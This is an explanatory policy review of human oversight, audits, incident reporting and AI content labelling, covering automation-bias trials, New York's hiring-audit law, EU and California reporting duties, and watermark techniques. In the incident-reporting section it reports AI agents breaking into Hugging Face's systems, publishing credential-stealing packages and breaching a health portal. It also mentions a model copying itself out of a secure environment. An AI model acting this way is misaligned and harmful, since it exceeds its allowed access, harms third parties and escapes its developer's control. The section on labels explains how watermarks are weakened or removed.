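In a 2024 trial that is now mostly of historical interest, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the doctors who had access to it.

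Later trials tested what doctors do when the model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the errors must have lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

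The trial remains informative even though better models have replaced ChatGPT-4o, because the researchers planted the errors. Newer models would make such errors less often, but doctors would not necessarily be better at noticing them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where human judgement should help most. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by 5 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

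Fact-checkers made the opposite mistake and gave the AI too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by agreeing with it. They gave it too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge.

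These results are more consistent than they seem, because the same reviewer can trust the machine too much in some cases and too little in others. Too much trust leads reviewers to miss the machine's errors, which lowers *c*, and too little leads them to overturn sound decisions, which raises *f*. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would then reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

Doctors may also behave differently at work. In a clinical trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, the researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's report from those of doctors who did not. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* treats this as strong evidence that the doctors were not copying the AI. It is weaker evidence that they would have caught the AI's errors, because the trial did not test them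 with planted errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias has two forms. People fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow its advice although other evidence contradicts it. Green cites research showing that both persist after training and after explicit instructions to check. Experience helps to some extent. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which false alarms from an AI cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This suggests that human review may work less well for the most capable models.

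Reviewers often have no information that the machine lacks. Suppose a recruiter working alone would misjudge 20% of applicants. If the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the recruiter could in principle correct 80% of the software's errors. But both read the same application form, which may mislead both. If the recruiter would also misjudge half of the applicants the software gets wrong, the recruiter could correct at most 50% of its errors. Alex Moehring, an economist who worked on the fact-checking experiment, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to account for this overlap. They treat the machine's agreement as independent confirmation of their judgment, when it is only partly independent.

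Workload makes checking worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. The paper concludes that too many uninformative requests lead users to allow everything.

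Errors are also rare when the machine is accurate. A benefits officer who reviews 40 files a day from a system with a 0.5% error rate will see about one error a week. An officer who catches 30% of errors will catch one about every three weeks, and may never find out about the rest. Few people stay alert, or improve, under those conditions. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer face a similar problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how they read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

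### Designs that help

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the machine's reasoning to reviewers helps them. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions. People can notice bad advice without knowing the right answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but did not establish that the explanations were the cause.

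Reviewers can instead record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents them from anchoring on its answer, and they can look harder at cases where the two judgements differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this and suggests asking for a written reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. Otherwise, agreeing is always easier. But the reviewer has to do the whole job every time, so the machine saves no labour.

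Sending people only the uncertain cases saves much more. Suppose the system in the first example marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and 150 of its 200 errors are among them. The reviewer corrects 45 of these and wrongly overturns 17 of the 850 sound decisions, which leaves

*200 − 45 + 17 = 172*

errors. Reviewing everything would have left 336 and taken ten times as long. The reviewer has not become any better, but errors now make up 15% of the cases they see.

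In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the design that worked best let the machine decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the machine's estimate on those cases added almost nothing. Since seeing a model's answer can also mislead people, it may often be better to hide it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) extends this division of work to parts of a case, so that an expert might check only the factors on which human judgement would add most.

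AI could save radiologists much of the work of breast screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested an AI system on past examinations from Norway's screening programme. If the system alone had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores, it would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many extra cancers radiologists could find with the time saved, which the study did not measure because it was retrospective.

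Routing works only if the machine is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In the example, 50 errors never reach a person. Occasionally reviewing a random sample of the machine's confident decisions would show whether that number was growing. A law that requires a person to approve every decision forbids routing.

Other AI models can help reviewers decide which advice to check. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in half of it. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

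Employers can also plant errors to test their reviewers, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. With 100 planted errors, an employer could estimate the share a reviewer catches to within about nine percentage points. To encounter 100 real errors at a 2% error rate, the reviewer would have to read 5,000 files, and somebody would have to know which ones were wrong. Employers could measure *f* in the same way by planting sound decisions. The planted errors need to resemble the machine's real ones, because a reviewer may catch crude fakes and still miss subtle errors that the machine makes. An essay in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight, and reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and repeated practice.

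### What it costs to review everything

Software companies are a good place to observe what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its code changes per developer with AI and did so within ten months. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

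The company coped partly by having people do more reviews but mostly by handing review to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of changes. For people to review every change, the company would have needed 47% more human reviews, even if many of them were approvals without comment.

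Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. Either much of the earlier human review had caught little that mattered, or no one had yet noticed the harm. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and does not measure whether code becomes harder to maintain.

Open-source AI projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but the rate fell below 30% for contributors who ran fleets of AI agents. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty with the volume, though they may have adopted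 it because they were already overloaded.

### What a human driver would cost in injuries

Requiring a human driver can lead to more injuries as well as higher costs. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. The analysis covers more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo's estimate is 55 fewer, a 95% reduction.

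If a law had replaced those cars with average human drivers, it would have caused about 3.1 extra injury crashes per million miles. Waymo has passed four million miles a week, and at that pace there would be about 12 extra injury crashes a week. A serious one would occur roughly every eight or nine days, which is close to Waymo's earlier estimate.

Waymo produced these figures and has an obvious interest in them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had in the same four cities, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage.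 IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that it counted only 64 such crashes in driverless operation, so the result for any one city is uncertain.

Deaths are too rare to compare. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean only three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Their record is therefore poor evidence about driverless trucks on motorways.

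A mandate's effect on crashes also depends on what the human would do. If a safety operator sat behind the wheel while the software drove, the crash rate would not return to the average driver's. The operator might prevent some crashes and cause others by intervening at the wrong moment, and we can't tell from Waymo's driverless record which effect would be larger. But paying an operator for every car would make rides more expensive, and some passengers would drive themselves instead. If average human drivers had driven half of the miles, there would have been about 420 more injury crashes, not counting any that operators prevented or caused in the other half.

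### Answerability and the right to a hearing

None of these experiments tested whether anyone is accountable for a decision or whether the person it affects gets a hearing. A reviewer who never improves the machine's accuracy could still explain a refusal and listen to an objection. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, when the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

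But a reviewer who silently approves hundreds of files does nothing for that person. Like Elish, Green worries that junior staff will take the blame for a system that others chose. Green proposes that agencies publish their reasons for using an algorithm, along with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and wait for public approval before using it. Senior officials would then have to answer for the system as a whole.

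Hearings on request could serve people better than a review of every file, and might improve accuracy too. Suppose half of the 200 people with wrong decisions in the first example contest them, and so do 2% of the 9,800 people with correct ones. The reviewer then sees 296 cases, about a third of them wrong, and hears from people who know facts the machine lacked. Even if the reviewer were no better at spotting errors than before, errors would fall from 200 to about 174.

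But as Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or means to contest a decision, and the harm may be done before they get a hearing. Someone who relies on benefits to pay rent needs the hearing before the payments stop, as the Supreme Court required in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

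## Whether audits, incident reports and provenance labels reduce harm

A human reviewer looks at one decision at a time, while audits, incident reports and provenance labels can reveal problems that affect thousands of decisions. They reduce harm only if companies comply, the information reveals a real problem, and somebody acts on it. Suppose 200 employers in a city each use a hiring tool that discriminates. If half of the tools are audited, the auditors detect the problem in half of those, and the employers fix half of the problems detected, only 25 tools improve. Most research on these rules has measured whether companies comply. Some has examined the quality of the information, but very little has measured harm.

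### New York City's hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

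Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 95% may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software could have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters say they give it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

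Employers also have a financial reason not to look for bias. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts all year. A published audit that shows a wide gap could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case, which could cost much more.

The state comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency that enforces the law waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached it. The agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not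 used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

A better helpline would fix only part of this, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including that it interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money and staff.

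### What the published audits reveal

Even a published audit may reveal little about the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

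Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women would lie between

*45 / (100 + 50) = 30% and (45 + 50) / (100 + 50) ≈ 63%*

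The impact ratio could then be as low as 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the mix of groups were the same as among the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8 even before any allowance for missing data. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, especially in a small group, but it is a good reason to investigate. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

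Nobody knows whether New York's Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that the published information cannot show whether discrimination has gone up or down. Researchers could measure it without the employers' help by sending out matched fictitious applications. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes a well-known experiment of this kind, in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than similar résumés with black-sounding names. Comparing employers covered by the law with similar ones elsewhere, before and after it took effect, would come much closer to measuring harm than counting audits does, but no such study appears to exist.

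### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have their emissions audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned 473 plants to the old system or a new one. Under the new one, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

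Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulate pollution, while the researchers measured 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant was within the limit when it was over. The plants they audited then reduced their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The Gujarat experiment is unusual because it measured harm as well as the auditors' honesty. It changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. The plants also had good reason to respond, since the regulator could shut them down. A second experiment with the same regulator over the same period more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants and found little effect on average pollution. The regulator mostly punished extreme violators, which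 its own inspectors already tended to find without the extra inspections.

New York City has adopted none of Gujarat's reforms. Employers there pick their own auditors, so an auditor known for harsh reports may get less work.

### Auditing a frontier developer

Auditors of frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the instruments that auditors in Gujarat could use to measure chimney emissions, and they depend on the companies for access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for private reviews of these companies, would let auditors interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, how it was trained, how the company divides its computing power, and records of management decisions. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, to protect secrets.

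The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, which the proposal recommends soon for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a developer determined to mislead its auditors may succeed.

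Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. A company can change a model or the software around it within days, so under the proposal, findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal leaves open who should pay them and calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company. A central fund like the one in Gujarat is an obvious candidate. Assigning auditors at random would be harder while so few organisations have the expertise to audit a frontier developer.

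The proposal depends on insurers, customers and governments to impose consequences for a bad audit. It recommends, for instance, that governments require audits of the AI they buy. No published study appears to have compared the safety of audited and unaudited developers, and the small number of frontier developers makes such a comparison difficult.

### When companies comply only on paper

The accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Mökander notes that safety audits can similarly turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely.

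Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why a company might settle for paperwork. A vendor chooses how much to document and how much to spend on making its AI system safer. Customers insist on a minimum amount of documentation before they buy. After that, they monitor the system only if they could do something about a problem, such as getting compensation or switching to a competitor. The vendor pays a penalty only if there is evidence of harm. Its effort on safety is

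*(penalty ÷ cost of safety work) × (exposure through documents and customers + exposure through independent audits)*

"Exposure" here means roughly how likely harm is to produce evidence a regulator can use. Supplying more documentation than customers demand would cost the vendor money and raise its exposure, so the vendor supplies exactly what they demand. The table gives results for a worked example in which a vendor that made no effort would have a 60% chance of causing harm.

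| Setting | Safety effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

The vendor produces the same documents in all three cases, so a regulator who checked only the paperwork would see no difference between the safest vendor and the most dangerous one.

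Strong enough independent audits would eliminate the harm in this example even if customers could not switch. But a vendor-controlled audit only adds documentation. The numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson have not tested the model on real companies, though it fits fairly well with experience in New York, where employers can technically comply with the law by using an audit of someone else's applicants.

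### What counts as an incident

An incident-reporting rule must define which events count, and that definition largely determines what the authority learns. The company must notice the event, decide whether it meets the definition and file a report in time. The authority then has to investigate or warn others. The table compares the main systems.

| System | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
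| EU AI Act, as its code of practice applies it | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for most others |
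| US aviation's voluntary system | Pilots, controllers and other staff | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report a "serious incident" involving their most capable general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models.

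OpenAI told the European AI Office about the July 2026 attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, but it is unclear whether the law required it to. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and "property" in the law seems to mean physical objects, which the attack did not damage. The European Commission's guidelines and its voluntary code of practice, neither of which binds companies or courts, add "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the list of reportable incidents. Their examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach counts even when the model is the attacker.

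The dispute has practical consequences. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded a software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

The AI Act may also miss models that a company never releases, because it applies most clearly to models on the European market. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but a second model, which OpenAI released to the public that month, also took part and gave the attack a clearer link to the Act. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI could have argued more easily that it had nothing to report.

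SB 53 has a similar gap. Three of its four categories of reportable incident require physical harm. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The category for catastrophic harm starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it probably shares these weaknesses despite its shorter deadline.

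### What happens after a report

An incident report under California's SB 53 need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a brief description. The law does not let the state's emergency services office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office can share reports within the state government and with federal officials, but not with other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The public gets only a yearly summary. Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reports partly so that developers could learn from one another's failures, but SB 53 makes no provision for that.

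Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend changes. The Institute for Law and AI suggests that developers report specific events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anybody is hurt. Defining incidents by observable events makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that it has nothing to report. The Institute also wants California to require reports of near misses, compel records and testimony, and send confidential warnings to other developers.

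Burnat and Davidson's model gives a rough idea of how much coverage matters. In their example, incident reporting could replace independent audits and eliminate the harm if

*share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form × sanction ≥ 0.42*

If the sanction equals 1, the regulator has to learn of at least 42% of incidents. A law that defines incidents narrowly might reveal far fewer. Doubling the sanction would halve the required share, but it would also give companies more to gain from not reporting incidents, an effect the model does not include.

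SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and no published research appears to have measured whether it or the EU's reporting duty has prevented harm.

### Lessons from cars and aircraft

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 the agency extended this to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

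Incident reports have led to repairs in a few cases. NHTSA investigated Waymo after its cars repeatedly ran into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo changed its software and in 2025 formally recalled about 1,200 cars. The fix probably prevented some crashes, although Waymo might have made it without the reporting order.

Another case shows why regulators have to check what companies tell them. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Video of the crash made the omission easy to prove, but a regulator that receives a brief description of an AI model's behaviour may have nothing comparable to check it against.

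The United States encourages people in aviation to report their own mistakes. In 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs it, not the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations. NASA removes names and other identifying details, analyses the reports and issues safety alerts. The FAA generally waives fines and licence suspensions for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

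The system has collected about two million reports, and flying has become much safer. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. The protection also suits individual pilots better than AI companies. A pilot who reports a mistake has usually risked their own life too, whereas a company might use leniency to escape responsibility for a danger it knowingly created.

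### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how often people report as well as how often things go wrong:

*reports = incidents × share reported*

If a new rule cuts incidents from 100 to 80 a year while the share reported rises from 30% to 60%, reports increase from 30 to 48. The rule would look like a failure even though it was working.

In the first crash data collected under the American order, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems between July 2021 and May 2022. Tesla had many such cars on the road, which automatically sent it crash data. Other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned people not to use the counts to compare manufacturers, partly because it did not know how far each company's cars had driven.

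To find out whether harm is falling, a regulator needs a measure that does not depend on companies' willingness to report. Police records and insurance claims provide this for cars, but no good equivalent exists for most harms from AI. In its first years, an AI reporting system that receives many reports of near misses and minor failures is probably working better than one that receives almost none.

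### How content gets a label and loses it

Provenance rules rely on three main techniques. One is signed metadata, in which the software that makes an image attaches a record of how it did so, computes a short code from the image, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone has altered the image, the code no longer matches. But the record is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload.

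A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. In text, the generator can use a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before it picks each word, then favour one half. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 words from the favoured halves. If a passage contains 140, the number of standard deviations above the average is

*(140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7*

A text watermark makes a model favor certain words, which a detector then counts. A watermarked passage can contain so many of them that the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in ten million. If someone rewrites the passage, the count can fall to a level that ordinary text reaches about 9% of the time, and the watermark is then useless as evidence. Image watermarks survive cropping and compression better, but in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao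 and colleagues removed them by adding noise to an image and having another model reconstruct it. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can often switch the watermark off.

The third technique is a visible label, such as a logo on a video or a line of text under it. Viewers can read it without special tools, but anyone can crop it out. Labels can also be wrong. In 2024 Meta marked some real photographs "Made with AI" because the photographers had used an editing tool that left AI metadata in the file. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after the photographers complained.

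### Who has to label what

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties took effect in August 2026, though generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects their marks. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to look for provenance data and show it to users, and from 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to offer a way to mark genuine recordings.

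China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further. They cover text as well, and providers must add both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata. If it is missing, but a user says the content is AI-made or the platform detects signs of this, the platform must warn viewers that the content may be AI-made.

### Whether platforms show the labels

The best-known tests of platforms' labelling predate most of these duties. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with signed metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. That month the publication Indicator reported that several major platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. Pinterest performed best, labelling 55%.

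These tests measured how well the platforms kept voluntary promises, so results may improve in California after January 2027. Researchers could repeat them cheaply.

When labels are this patchy, their absence means little. Suppose a person sees 1,000 images, of which 200 are AI-made, and the platform labels 30% of those. Among the 940 images without a label, 140 are AI-made:

*140 / 940 ≈ 15%*

The viewer should have put the chance that any given image was AI-made at 20% before looking for a label. Finding no label should lower that only to 15%, but a viewer who believes that platforms label AI content might lower it almost to zero.

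### What labels do to belief

Experiments confirm that people notice labels, but labels do not always change beliefs in a useful way. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labeling them "false" had about three times the effect. A provenance label describes how content was made, but readers treat it as a mild warning about whether the content is true. This helps when AI content is mostly misleading but does harm when it is mostly accurate.

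In other cases labels change very little. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them as much as they did everyone else. This is reasonable if the arguments were good, since the quality of an argument does not depend on who wrote it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that a fake video confession still influenced people's judgements of guilt after a specific warning, even among those who believed the warning. That influence is harder to justify, because a fake video persuades by seeming to record a real event.

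Labels may also make people trust unlabelled content too much. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when only some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people rated the unmarked false ones as more accurate than they otherwise would have. That experiment tested warnings about truth, and AI labels might have a weaker effect. But if they work the same way, fakes that platforms failed to label would seem more credible.

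These experiments measured belief, persuasion and willingness to share, not losses to fraud or damage to reputations. Criminals who clone a voice to ask a victim's family for money will not label the call. Labelling a sexual image as fake does not stop it from humiliating the person it depicts. Labels are more likely to prevent harm when someone shares a fake without meaning to deceive.

No published study appears to have measured whether a labelling law has reduced fraud, harassment or election deception. Researchers could start by comparing China's fraud records from before and after September 2025, since its rules have applied for the longest. But voice cloning and other AI tools improved over the same period, so fraud could have risen even if the labels helped.

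## Which instrument suits which harm

An instrument can work against one harm and fail against another, even when both involve the same technology. Labels on AI-generated content, for example, work when people share it honestly but not when they use it for deliberate fraud. Five features of a harm explain most of the difference: whether it is reversible, how soon it becomes visible, whether the victim can trace it to someone, how much people lose if the activity stops, and whether the activity can move elsewhere.

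### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits after an accident. Lawsuits have the advantage that companies usually know more about their products than regulators do, and courts have work to do only when something goes wrong. But the threat of a lawsuit deters too little if the company could not pay for all the harm or expects to escape being sued. On average, a company that causes harm pays

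*chance of having to pay × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)*

A company may pay too little for the harm it causes because it lacks the money or because few victims win claims, and these problems need different instruments. A lab with $100 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage would pay only 10% of the harm, even if it were certain to lose in court. An employer whose software cost each wrongly rejected applicant $10,000 would pay just 1% of the harm if only one applicant in a hundred found out and won a claim. Audits, incident reports and provenance labels can raise the chance that someone has to pay. Irreversible harm on the scale of a catastrophe needs rules beforehand, because those measures cannot make a company rich enough to cover the damage, and compensation would be useless if nobody survived to receive it.

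Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked whether a regulator who is unsure what compliance costs should charge for a harmful activity or cap it. A charge fixes what companies pay for each unit but leaves the amount of activity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. In his approximation, the advantage of the charge is

*σ² × (slope of marginal cost − slope of marginal harm) / (2 × slope of marginal cost²)*

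Here *σ²* measures the uncertainty about costs, and marginal harm is the harm from one more unit of activity. The charge is better if each unit does about as much harm as the last, and the cap is better if marginal harm climbs steeply. An employer's hundredth biased rejection does roughly as much damage as its first, so a fine for each one makes sense. With frontier AI, one more jump in capability might take a model beyond human control, which favours a cap. Regulators can't use Weitzman's formula to decide where to set that cap, because nobody knows at what level of capability control would be lost.

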